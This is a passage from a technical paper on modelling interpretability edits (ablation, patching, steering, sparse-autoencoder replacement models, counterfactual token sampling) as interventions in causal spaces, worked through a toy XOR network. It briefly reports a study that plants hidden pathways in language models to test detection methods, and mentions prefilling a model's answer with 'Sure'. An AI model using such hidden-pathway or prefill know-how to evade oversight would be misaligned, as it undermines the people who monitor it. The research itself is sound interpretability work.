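| Hold a2 fixed | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hold a3 fixed | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Add the vector e1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

These are three different activations, and the rest of the network may respond differently to each. "Setting feature 1 to 1" does not specify which one.

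This restriction differs from the correlations in earlier examples. The XOR network never produces h1 = 0 with h2 = 1 by itself, but the program stores the two numbers separately, so an engineer can overwrite either one. An engineer can also overwrite a head's attention weights individually, even though they normally add up to 1. The three projections all come from one stored vector of two numbers, so no edit can set all three independently.

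Sparse autoencoders create the same problem on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. The encoder computes a value for each feature, most of them zero, and the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds the results.

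We can build a simple autoencoder from the three directions, with features fi = max(0, ai) and decoder output f1·e1 + f2·e2 + f3·e3. If we set the features to (1, 1, 0), the decoder outputs e1 + e2 = −e3, which the encoder maps to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If we set them to (1, 1, 1), the decoder outputs the zero vector, which the encoder maps to (0, 0, 0). The features do not keep the values we set, so axiom (ii) fails.

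The product requirement restricts only what someone can force. A feature's value is a function of the activation, so "feature 1 is above 1/2" is an ordinary event, and a causal space can give its probability after someone forces an earlier head. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* also allows an event to describe the forced values. We can take the whole activation vector as the coordinate and ask whether forcing it to any vector with feature 1 above 1/2 always changes the probability of some output. This covers all possible values of the other features, so we don't have to choose them, but it can't isolate the effect of changing a single feature.

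To force features individually, we can add them to the network as separate variables. The result is known as a replacement model. It computes the activation v as usual and then performs three further steps:

1. The encoder computes the features f1, f2, … from v, and the program stores each one separately.
2. The program calculates the error r, which is v minus the decoder's reconstruction of it.
3. The decoder adds up the directions according to the stored features, and the program adds r. The result, v′, replaces v as the input to the rest of the network.

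Any combination of feature values is now possible. If we force the features to (1, 1, 0), they keep these values, because they are not recomputed from v′. The construction for ordinary networks then gives a causal space with v, the features, r and v′ among its coordinates. The values (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) still have the same effect on the output, because the decoder maps both to the same vector, but they are now different outcomes.

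The program must compute the error r from the encoder's original feature values. If it recalculated r after someone changed a feature, r would cancel the change exactly, so v′ would always equal v and no feature would affect the output.

Unless someone intervenes on a feature, the error or v′ itself, v′ equals v and the rest of the network behaves as it did before. The original causal space is therefore a marginal space of the new one. This holds for every dictionary, including a useless one. Two dictionaries can produce replacement models that give the same results for every intervention on the original components but differ in which features matter. Each change to a feature corresponds to a real edit of the original network, in which v′ overwrites v, so its effect on the output is real. Whether the edit changes only that feature depends on the dictionary.

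Some replacement models substitute learned features for an entire MLP, which also replaces part of the computation. If such a model leaves out the error term, its outputs can differ from those of the original even without an intervention, and its causal space then describes a different network.

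## Ablation, patching and steering as interventions

Ablation and patching overwrite an activation, so they fit Park and colleagues' definition of an intervention, in which a modeller chooses the coordinates U, a new law Q for them and an internal mechanism L. Steering instead adds a vector to the activation the network has computed. The glossary in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) makes the same distinction, writing linear steering as h ↦ h + αv and using "intervention" for replacing an activation with a target value. A causal space can still represent steering as an intervention, but only if U includes much more than the steered activation.

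### Overwriting an activation

The table gives U, Q and L for common edits to the XOR network.

| Edit | U | Q | L | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of h2 | {h2} | Point mass at 0 | Fixed by the axioms | 0, 1, 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Mean ablation of h2 | {h2} | Point mass at 1/4, the mean of h2 | Fixed by the axioms | −1/2, 1/2, 3/2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
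| Resampling h2 from the dataset | {h2} | 0 with probability 3/4, 1 with probability 1/4 | Fixed by the axioms | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with probabilities 1/16, 2/16, 4/16, 6/16, 3/16 |
| Patching h2 from input (0, 1) into base input (1, 1) | {x1, x2, h2} | Point mass at (1, 1, 0) | Hard | 2 with certainty |
| Steering h1 by +1 | {x1, x2, h1} | Fair input bits, with h1 = x1 + x2 + 1 | The steered computation of h1 | 1, 2 with probability 1/2 each |

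To resample h2, we run the network on a second, randomly chosen input, the donor, and copy its h2 into the current run. The donor is chosen independently of the current input, so h1 and h2 become independent. For example, y = 1 requires h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, which has probability 1/2 · 3/4 = 6/16. With probability 6/16, the output is −2, −1 or 2, values the undisturbed network never produces.

All three ablations remove the information that h2 carries about the input, but they disagree about how much damage this does.

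| Edit to h2 | Average output | Share of runs with the right output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Resampling | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/2 |

Mean ablation reduces performance the most if we count exact answers and the least if we measure squared error. A claim that ablating a component reduces performance by some amount is therefore incomplete without Q, the distribution of the component's replacement values.

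Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state the distributions of both interventions and inputs behind every score. In one of Asiaee's examples, the experimenter swaps each internal variable for its value on a donor input with probability p, and changing p from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the claim under test. Suppose we do this to the XOR network's two hidden units, with one donor for both. The output can differ from 0 and 1 only when exactly one unit is swapped, and it then does so with probability 3/8. The overall probability is therefore 2p(1 − p) · 3/8, which is about 7% for p = 0.1 and 19% for p = 0.5. No single do(U, Q, L) describes this experiment, because U varies from run to run, so we have to average over the possible choices of U.

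Estimating such averages also takes many runs. By the formula Asiaee uses, a researcher who fixes the number of runs in advance needs 18,445 of them to estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

### Patching with a fixed base input

Cirillo and colleagues classify patching from another input as "interchange ablation", alongside zero and mean ablation. A patching experiment usually holds the base input fixed, unlike an ablation that averages over the dataset, so U has to include the input.

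Researchers often choose a "clean" input, on which the network shows some behaviour, and a "corrupted" one, on which it doesn't. They then copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. Asiaee gives a normalised recovery score for this:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), clipped to lie between 0 and 1

Let the clean input be (0, 1), with output 1, and the corrupted input (1, 1), with output 0. Copying h2 from the clean run gives an output of 2, so the fraction is 2, which is clipped to a perfect score of 1. Copying h1 instead gives an output of −1 and a fraction of −1, which is clipped to 0. Copying h2 alone overshoots the clean output, and h1 also has to change to reproduce it. But someone who saw only the scores would conclude that h2 accounts for the whole difference between the two inputs.

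The way researchers pair the inputs also matters. Suppose the base input is random and the donor is the same input with x1 flipped. For the base inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the copied values of h2 are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the outputs are 0, −1, 1 and 2. The copied h2 has the same law as in resampling, but the output has a different one. To represent the pairing, Q has to be a joint law for the input and h2, but an intervention on h2 alone specifies a law only for h2.

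### Steering one activation

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering as adding λv to the activation at every token position, where v is a fixed vector and λ sets the strength. A common way to obtain v is to subtract the model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set.

Suppose we add 1 to h1 in the XOR network on every run. The output increases by 1, so it is 1 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 2 for the other two.

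An intervention on {h1} cannot reproduce this. We can choose Q to be the distribution of the steered h1, which is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, but h1 then no longer depends on the input bits, while h2 still does. The output is 1 if h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, or if h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, which has probability 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4.

Intervening on both hidden units does better because we can choose their joint law. If we give (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the output has the right law but no longer depends on the input.

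| Method | Probability of y = 1 | Probability of y = 1 and input (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual steering | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Intervention on {h1} | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Intervention on {h1, h2} | 1/2 | 1/8 |

A researcher who checked only the overall frequency of each output would not notice that intervening on the whole layer had stopped the input from affecting the output.

### Why U must contain every ancestor

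Like the changed bias of h2, steering needs a U that reaches back to the input. Nothing outside U affects U after an intervention, so U must contain every ancestor of the steered activation, meaning everything that it depends on directly or through other components. (The only possible exceptions are components that make no difference to the activation, whatever else someone forces.)

Including the ancestors is also enough. We take L to be the steered network's causal mechanism for the coordinates in U. If a later intervention forces a set S, L gives the values of all the coordinates in U, and the original kernel for S∪U computes the rest. The result agrees with the steered network under every later intervention because the edit didn't change any component outside U, and no such component affects U.

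For h1 in the XOR network, U is {x1, x2, h1}. Forcing x1 to 1 under L leaves x2 as a fair bit and sets h1 to x2 + 2. Forcing h1 leaves x1 and x2 as fair bits.

In the new causal space, h1 stands for the activation after steering, so forcing it to 0 overwrites the steering. A program might instead set the activation to 0 and then add the steering vector, which would give 1. To represent both possibilities, the modeller needs separate coordinates for the activation before and after steering.

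A smaller U is enough if we only need the new measure and will not intervene again. It can contain just the input and the steered activation, because Q can specify the steered value for each input. Suppose we add 1 to the output y and take U = {x1, x2, y}. The joint law of all five coordinates is correct. But if we then force h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1), the steered network gives 2 + 1 = 3, while this causal space keeps y at 1. To make y respond to h2, we have to add both hidden units to U, which then contains all the coordinates.

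The same happens on a larger scale in GPT-2. Its 156 attention heads and MLPs, together with the input and output, make 158 coordinates. A head in the last layer depends on the input and the 143 components of the 11 earlier layers, so steering it requires a U with 145 coordinates, including the head itself. The intervention uses only 2^13 of the original 2^158 kernels.

In an SCM, the same edit changes one structural equation and leaves the other 156 unchanged. For the XOR network, the new equation is h1 := max(0, x1 + x2) + 1. Asiaee treats edits to a network as changes to one or more equations, and classifies the replacement of a group of units with a linear map plus a constant as a soft intervention. The SCM shows explicitly which part of the network has changed, while do(U, Q, L) leaves that information implicit in L.

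### Making the steering strength a coordinate

We can avoid the large U by adding a coordinate s for the steering strength. Let

h1 := max(0, x1 + x2) + s

and let P give s = 0 probability 1. Steering by 1 is then a hard intervention that forces s to 1. The inputs still vary as usual, h1 still responds to them, and later interventions on other components work correctly. If we drop s from the causal space, we recover the original one.

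This is probably the better choice for most experiments. A single coordinate covers every strength and can feed into many places, as in Mishra and colleagues' definition, which adds the same vector at every token position. With the first method, U would have to include all those positions and their ancestors.

A drawback of this method is that the modeller must decide in advance which edits to allow. The original causal space has no coordinate s to force, so the method adds s and then intervenes on the enlarged space. Adding s doubles the number of kernels, from 32 to 64, and steering in a different direction needs another coordinate. An SCM with s as a variable would work in the same way.

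*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* and Behnam and Wang's extension of it instead let Q depend on an outcome ω. Q is constant for a hard intervention and varies with ω for a soft one. For steering, Q could set h1 to one more than its value in ω. But we also need to specify which parts of ω the edit leaves unchanged. Suppose we draw ω from P, add 1 to its h1 and apply the original kernel for h1. That kernel draws new input bits, so y = 1 has probability 1/4 again. If we use the kernel for {x1, x2, h1} instead, the bits stay the same and the answer is right, but this requires the same U as before.

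None of these methods works in general if the causal space leaves out the input. Suppose we keep only h1 and y. Forcing h1 to c gives y = c with probability 3/4 and y = c − 2 with probability 1/4. To predict the effect of adding 1 to h1, we need to know how y responds on the runs where h1 would have been 0, but the kernel gives only an average over all runs. In the XOR network, forcing h1 to 1 gives y = 1 on the runs where h1 would have been 0 and y = −1 on the runs where it would have been 2. Suppose a second system swaps these two outputs and is otherwise identical. The two systems have the same causal space for h1 and y, but steering h1 by 1 gives y = −1 a quarter of the time in the second system and never in the first.

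### Activations that no input produces

Editing activations can produce values that the network never produces on its own. In normal runs, the XOR network's hidden layer takes only the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). If we copy h1 from one run and h2 from another, we can also get (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), which give outputs of −2, −1 and 2.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Patching individual coordinates between activations in a set is guaranteed to produce another member of the set only if the set is a product, meaning that it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. A disc is not a product. Combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point outside the disc, √2 times the radius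 from the centre.

The outcomes of a causal space include all these extra combinations, while P records which activations occur naturally.

Mishra and colleagues prove a stronger result for steering. There are only countably many prompts, so a language model can produce only countably many activations without steering. If the model has a smooth activation function, such as GELU, a steered activation has probability zero of exactly matching any of them. The probability is over the random initial weights, and the result still holds after a finite amount of training. Even a steering vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token position will almost surely fail to match at the next. The result does not apply to the XOR network, because its weights and inputs are small whole numbers. Adding 1 to h1 on the input (0, 0) gives the activation (1, 0), which the input (0, 1) produces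 without steering.

A steered activation could be very close to a natural one without matching it exactly. But Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three widely used language models, and even the closest activations they found were far from the steered ones.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations away from the natural distribution:

- adding the difference between two average activations, in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and 4 token positions
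- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, in the same model, with 2,000 vectors
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a change of axes and then swaps some of the new coordinates between runs, with 1,000 vectors

Grant and colleagues measured how far edited activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance one has to move the points of one set to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

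### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not affect the computation that a claim is about. In the XOR network, adding (2, 1) to the hidden layer changes y by 2 − 2·1 = 0, so this divergence is harmless for a claim about how the whole layer affects the output, but not for a claim about h1 alone.

They call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the edit. To see how this can mislead, we can add a unit to the XOR network:

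h3 = max(0, h1 − 2·h2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h3

On all four inputs, h3 is 0, so the network behaves as before. If we force h2 to 0, then on the input (1, 1), h1 is 2, h3 becomes 1, and the output is 2 − 0 − 2 = 0, which is correct. The outputs for the other three inputs are also correct. An ablation study would find that h2 is unnecessary, which is true in the sense that the network still computes XOR without it. But the intact network does use h2, because h3 becomes active only after h2 is ablated.

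Grant and colleagues give a similar example with four inputs and three ReLU units. The network assigns an activation to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Adding the difference between the class averages turns a class B activation into a class A one, but only by switching on a unit that natural class A activations never use. If they then move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, the unit switches off and the network no longer assigns the activation to class A. They take this to confirm that the hidden pathway caused the change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mixture is the midpoint between the two natural class A activations, which the network does not assign to class A either.

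An edit can also have a dormant effect, which leaves behaviour unchanged in some contexts but changes it in others. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

To remedy this, they penalise divergence while training DAS. For each edit, they average some natural activations that already have the values the edit is meant to produce, and penalise the distance between the edited activation and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small penalties reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic task with ten classes, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy remained above 99%.

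In the synthetic setting, runs with less divergence also tended to be more accurate on classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, but the effect was small. An increase of 0.01 in the distance corresponded to a loss of about 0.3 percentage points. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful.

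### Testing for hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, like h3 on the four input pairs. On those prompts, the original and altered models have the same P for their shared components, but different kernels. Liu and Chen could check whether each successful edit had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

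Across 1,405,500 interventions, distance from the natural activations was a poor guide to whether an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway or a genuine one. Each detection method's score is the probability that it ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that successes through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

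These results cast doubt on tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched activation if its variance-adjusted distance from the natural average is more than 2. It then labels the activation pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect, and harmless otherwise. But a researcher would also expect a large effect from patching a component that matters.

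Liu and Chen's own test limits each MLP neuron after the edit to the range it has on natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

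DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task, using models whose pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. Since DAS searches for any edit that gives the expected answer, it doesn't favor edits that work through the model's usual mechanism.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, with a version of DAS that could not use the main directions carrying the information. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are only partly reassuring, because the test often misses pathways that keep each neuron within its range.

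Other researchers try to keep activations natural while steering. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that, on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", steering along a curve fitted to natural activations gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes how stronger steering expresses a concept more clearly but risks making the text less fluent. To address this, it uses a diffusion model, a network that removes noise step by step, to bring the steered activation back towards natural activations.

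A causal space can represent these methods the same way as ordinary steering, with all the ancestors in U. Only the rule inside L changes. For the diffusion model, that rule is a random kernel, because the same steered activation can lead to different results.

### What kernels say about unnatural values

A trained network's weights determine its kernels, so the kernels are correct even at values that never occur naturally. But the kernels don't distinguish these values from ones that do.

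To make the distinction, we say that an intervention keeps a set W of coordinates natural if every event about W that has probability zero under P still has probability zero after the intervention. Forcing h2 to 0 keeps {h2} natural, but not {h1, h2}, because it produces the pair (2, 0), which has probability zero under P.

Whether an edit passes depends heavily on the choice of W. If W contains the input and the edited activation, no edit that changes the activation can pass on a finite dataset, because the network produces only one activation for each input. A more useful choice is a complete layer, from which the network computes everything that follows. If that layer stays natural, the rest of the computation is the same as on some ordinary input. Copying the XOR network's entire hidden layer from another run passes this test, but copying one hidden unit can fail it. Steering a transformer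 almost always fails it, however small the steering vector, by Mishra and colleagues' result.

Whether this failure matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who plans to deploy a steered model needs the kernels at exactly these unnatural values, because they describe how that model will behave. To explain how the unsteered model works, a researcher also needs evidence that the edit used the same pathways as that model. In the XOR network with h3, the kernel for h2 correctly predicts that the ablated network will still compute XOR, but the researcher has to examine h3 during the ablation to find out why.

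## Sampling steps and counterfactual questions about sampled outputs

In the networks discussed so far, the input was the only source of randomness. A language model that writes text adds another, because the program draws each token at random. This is easy to represent in a causal space, since a kernel can return any probability law, not just a point mass. It is harder to handle a question people often ask about sampled text: what would the model have written if one thing had been different and the random draws had been the same?

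### Generating text one token at a time

Suppose a transformer generates a text of n tokens. Each position t has one coordinate for its token, w_t, and one for each component's activation there. The network computes these activations from the tokens up to w_t, and the program then draws w_{t+1} from the resulting next-token distribution. A prompt fills the first positions and follows a distribution μ that we choose. To put texts of different lengths in one space, we can fill the positions after the end of each text with blanks.

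The kernels are constructed as they are for a single pass through a network, with an added sampling step. When S leaves a generated token free, the program draws it from the distribution the network has just computed, with independent noise for each draw.

If we keep only the tokens, there is a simple formula. Let q(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}) be the model's probability for a token after the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these numbers over all positions. When someone forces the tokens in S, a text w that agrees with the forced values has probability

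K_S(ω, {w}) = ∏_{t ∉ S} q(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Forcing a token therefore removes its factor from the product, while observing the token keeps every factor and divides the result by the probability of the observation.

Suppose a model writes three tokens. The first is a or b, with probability 0.5 each. The second is c with probability 0.9 after a and 0.1 after b, and otherwise it is d. The third is "good" with probability 0.8 after (a, c) and 0.2 after (b, c). After d, it is "good" with probability 0.5, whatever the first token was. Overall, the text ends in "good" with probability 0.62.

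| Tokens observed or forced | Probability of "good" after observing | Probability of "good" after forcing |
|---|---|---|
| First is a | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Second is c | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Second is d | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First is a, second is c | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First is b, second is c | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Observing c implies that the first token was a with probability 0.9, so "good" has probability 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74. Forcing c leaves the probability of a at 0.5, so "good" has probability 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. Inserting c into every text therefore makes "good" less common overall, even though texts that already contain c end in "good" more often than average.

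The answer is the same whether we observe a complete prefix, such as the first two tokens, or set it by intervention. If S consists of the first t positions, its factors depend only on the tokens in S, so they cancel when we condition. A complete prefix is therefore a source of everything that follows. A single token after the first usually isn't, because observing it also tells us about the tokens before it.

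This matters for prefilling, in which a user writes the first few words of a model's answer and lets the model continue. If the prompt is fixed, the continuations have the same distribution as when the model happens to produce those words itself, because it continues from the same prefix in both cases. If the prompts vary, the distributions can differ. For example, answers that the model itself begins with "Sure" may come mostly from harmless prompts, whereas prefilling puts "Sure" at the start of the answer to every prompt.

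### Mechanisms that respect time

To define a time-respecting mechanism formally, Park and colleagues label each coordinate with a time as well as a name, so the index set has the form T = W × T̃, where W is an ordered set of times. If U is the set of coordinates at one time and A is an event about an earlier time, the definition requires

K_S(ω, A) = K_{S∖U}(ω, A), for every set S and every outcome ω

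Forcing a later value never changes the probability of an earlier one, whatever other values are forced. In the three-token model, forcing the last token to be "good" leaves the probability that the first token is "a" at 0.5, whereas observing "good" raises it to 0.385/0.62, or about 0.62.

A token's position can serve as its time in models whose attention heads read only the current and earlier positions, as in most text generators. The layer number works as time for a single pass through GPT-2 but not during generation, because the last layer at position 1 affects the token at position 2, which affects the first layer at position 2. We can restore the order by using pairs of position and layer as times and comparing positions first.

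Park and colleagues prove that such a mechanism still respects time after a hard intervention. The theorem holds because hard interventions, unlike some others, cannot create new causal effects. Suppose an editor who changes the third token always rewrites the first to match. We can describe this as an intervention on U = {w1, w3} with an internal mechanism L in which w1 depends on w3. Forcing the third token then changes the first.

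The theorem covers steering only if the steering strength has its own coordinate, at an early enough time.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each step. Many samplers also add a little new noise as they go. Numbering the images in the order in which the program computes them, we can write

z_k = m_k(z_{k−1}) + σ_k · ε_k

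where z_0 is pure noise, m_k is a function computed by the network, σ_k is a fixed number and ε_k is fresh standard normal noise. The kernel for each step takes the current image to a normal distribution with mean m_k(z_{k−1}) and variance σ_k² for each pixel value. If σ_k is 0, the kernel is a point mass.

For a one-pixel image, let z_0 have mean 0 and variance 1, and let each step halve the current value and add noise with variance 3/4, so every z_k also has mean 0 and variance 1. Whether we force z_1 to be 2 or observe that it is 2, z_2 has mean 1 and variance 3/4. Forcing z_1 leaves the distribution of z_0 unchanged, but observing it changes the mean of z_0 to 1 and its variance to 3/4.

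Forcing z_1 to a value and observing that value give the same distribution over later images, because each step depends only on the image before it. Every intermediate image is therefore a source of all later ones, unlike a single token in a text. If a random text prompt also guides every step, the image is a source only together with the prompt.

The effect of an edit also depends on when it is made. Suppose a user wants to fix the left half of a picture and let the model fill in the right half. Overwriting the left half at an earlier step affects the right half, because the network computes each part of the next image from the whole current image. If the user overwrites only the final image, the right half stays the same because no steps remain. Even with an earlier edit, the right half need not follow its conditional law given the left half, for the same reason that forcing c differs from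 observing it.

With more and smaller steps, a suitably scaled chain approaches a continuous-time random process. An ordinary SCM cannot represent such a process, just as it cannot represent Brownian motion. Park and colleagues also point out that Brownian paths have no derivatives, which rules out causal models based on differentiable dynamics. A causal space provides a single description of an edit made "halfway through", which samplers with 50 steps and 1,000 steps both approximate. The theorem about hard interventions also holds in continuous time.

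The program takes a finite number of steps, and each image has the previous one as its parent. An ordinary SCM describes that computation completely. Someone who wants to know the effect of an edit at step 20 of a 50-step run gains nothing from the continuous version.

### The same randomness

Suppose a model gives the tokens a and b probability 0.5 each, and the program draws b. A slightly different prompt would have raised the probability of a to 0.6. With that prompt, would the model have written a?

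The kernel for the prompt gives a probability of 0.6, which is correct for a new run with new random numbers. If the question is instead about the original run, with its random numbers unchanged, the answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens.

One method, inverse-CDF sampling, draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides that interval among the tokens in a fixed order. With the original prompt, the program outputs a if u is at most 0.5 and b otherwise. With the new prompt, it outputs a if u is at most 0.6. Since the program output b with the original prompt, u lies between 0.5 and 1. It would have output a with the new prompt if u lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

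Other programs with the same next-token probabilities give other answers. The new prompt must produce a on 60% of draws, up from 50% with the original prompt, so at least 10% of all draws must switch from b to a, which is a fifth of the draws that gave b. All the draws that gave b could switch if the program lists the most probable token first and puts b first when there is a tie. It then outputs b for u up to 0.5 with the original prompt and a for u up to 0.6 with the new one. Any answer from 0.2 to 1 is therefore compatible with the same kernels, and fresh noise gives 0.6, the midpoint of that range.

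### Counterfactual text with Gumbel noise

Several papers answer such questions with the Gumbel-max trick. The program draws a separate noise value g_i for every token i from the standard Gumbel distribution, for example by computing −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. It then outputs the token with the largest log p_i + g_i, where p_i is the token's probability. This selects each token i with probability exactly p_i and makes the sampler a structural equation whose noise we can store.

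*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a language model as a structural model of this kind, and notes that counterfactual analysis requires the exact mechanism, not just the probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) defends the choice of Gumbel noise with a property called counterfactual stability. If the program drew token i, and a change to the prompt multiplies i's probability by at least as much as j's, then j cannot replace i. Gumbel-max has this property because i already had a higher total than j, and the change adds at least as much to i's total as to j's.

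With two tokens, stability is enough to determine the answer. Because a became more likely, every draw that gave a still gives a. Only the minimum 10% of draws switch, so the answer is again 0.2.

With three tokens, the methods can give completely different answers. Suppose a, b and c have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the program draws b. A filter that banned a would have raised the probabilities of b and c to 1/2 each.

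| Method | Probability that the token is still b |
|---|---|
| Inverse-CDF sampling, in the order a, b, c | 0 |
| Fresh noise | 1/2 |
| Gumbel-max | 1 |

Under inverse-CDF sampling, b occupied the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. After the filter removes a, that interval belongs to c, so every b becomes c even though b is now twice as likely. Under Gumbel-max, b had a higher total than c, and the filter changes both totals by the same amount, so b remains the output. Most people would probably find the Gumbel-max answer more sensible.

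Gumbel-max is not the only stable method, however. Suppose the probabilities of a, b and c change from 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8. If the program drew a, Gumbel-max keeps it with probability 12/13 and otherwise switches to b, whose probability has grown by a larger factor. Another stable method always keeps a, because it keeps any token whose probability has not fallen and replaces others only as often as the new probabilities require.

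A program can store the state of its random number generator and recreate the noise when needed. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* does this, so its method needs little more memory than ordinary generation. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) also reuses noise, to generate variants of student writing. It recovers Gumbel noise for a reference text, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise with the new next-token probabilities, aiming for a text that fits the new score but stays similar to the original.

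In the three-token model, suppose the program wrote b, c and "good", and we replace b with a. Both c and "good" become more likely, so replaying the noise gives c and "good" with certainty. With fresh noise, "good" has probability 0.77.

Replaying noise over a long text also requires choosing how to match the noise to the words. If each position reuses its original noise and the new text has an extra word near the start, each later word is sampled with noise first used for a different part of the sentence. The two texts may then diverge for reasons that have little to do with the change of prompt.

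An engineer who knows the sampler's code and has the stored random state can determine exactly what the program would have output, but that answer describes the network and the sampler together. Someone who has only the weights can calculate the 0.6 but cannot choose between 0.2 and 1.

### Kernels with three arguments

A causal space contains the 0.6 and nothing that would determine the other answer, because its kernels say what happens after an intervention and have no place for what someone observed beforehand. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Park and colleagues tentatively propose adding one. Their extended kernel is written

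K_{S,F}(ω, η, A)

Here ω contains the forced values, and η contains what someone observed. F is the collection of events that the observer could check. The number is the probability, given the observation, that A would have occurred if someone had forced the coordinates in S to their values in ω.

Besides measurability, the proposal has three conditions:

- If S is empty, the kernel is the ordinary conditional probability of A given F.
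- Forced coordinates keep their forced values, as in axiom (ii).
- If one observer sees less than another, the kernel for the first is the average of the kernel for the second over what the first cannot see.

If F contains only trivial events, the observer learns nothing and we recover the ordinary causal kernel K_S.

To apply this to the example, suppose the original prompt always occurs unless someone intervenes, and let k_a and k_b be the probabilities of a under the new prompt after observing a and b. The third condition requires their average to equal the ordinary kernel:

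0.5 · k_a + 0.5 · k_b = 0.6

Inverse-CDF sampling has k_a = 1 and k_b = 0.2, while fresh noise has 0.6 for both. Since neither number can exceed 1, k_b can be anything from 0.2 to 1. We found the same range by counting draws, so the conditions rule out exactly the impossible answers. Park and colleagues intend this, because they want the modeller to supply counterfactual probabilities as basic objects.

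Under the first condition, if an observer sees the whole outcome and nobody forces any coordinate, the conditional probability of what happened is 1. The imagined run must then be identical to the real one. Fresh noise can enter only if someone forces at least one coordinate, even to the value it already had. The proposal therefore can't describe a user who clicks "regenerate" and gets a different answer to the same prompt.

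### Two worlds in one space

*Counterfactual Spaces* removes this problem by giving the real and the imagined run separate coordinates in one product space. The first set of coordinates makes up the factual world and the second the counterfactual world, although the mathematics treats them alike.

A counterfactual probability space is a probability space of this form. Its measure P gives the distribution of each world and the dependence between them. The two extremes are independence, where learning about one world reveals nothing about the other, and synchronisation, where every event in one world has a partner in the other and, with probability 1, either both occur or neither does. For a fair coin, independent worlds contain separate tosses, while synchronised worlds can contain the same toss.

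A counterfactual causal space adds causal kernels, which must satisfy the two usual axioms and a third. Let T_F and T_CF be the coordinates of the factual and counterfactual worlds. Then

K_S(ω, A) = K_{S∩T_F}(ω, A), if A concerns only the factual world

and the same holds with T_CF for events about the counterfactual world. Nothing that someone does in one world can change the probabilities of events in the other. The axiom does not restrict events that involve both worlds, such as "the token is b in the factual world and a in the counterfactual one", and these are where a modeller records what the worlds share.

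In the example, each world has a prompt and a token. We force the new prompt in the counterfactual world only. The table gives the joint probabilities of the two worlds' tokens for each way of sampling.

| Factual token, counterfactual token | Shared noise (inverse-CDF) | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
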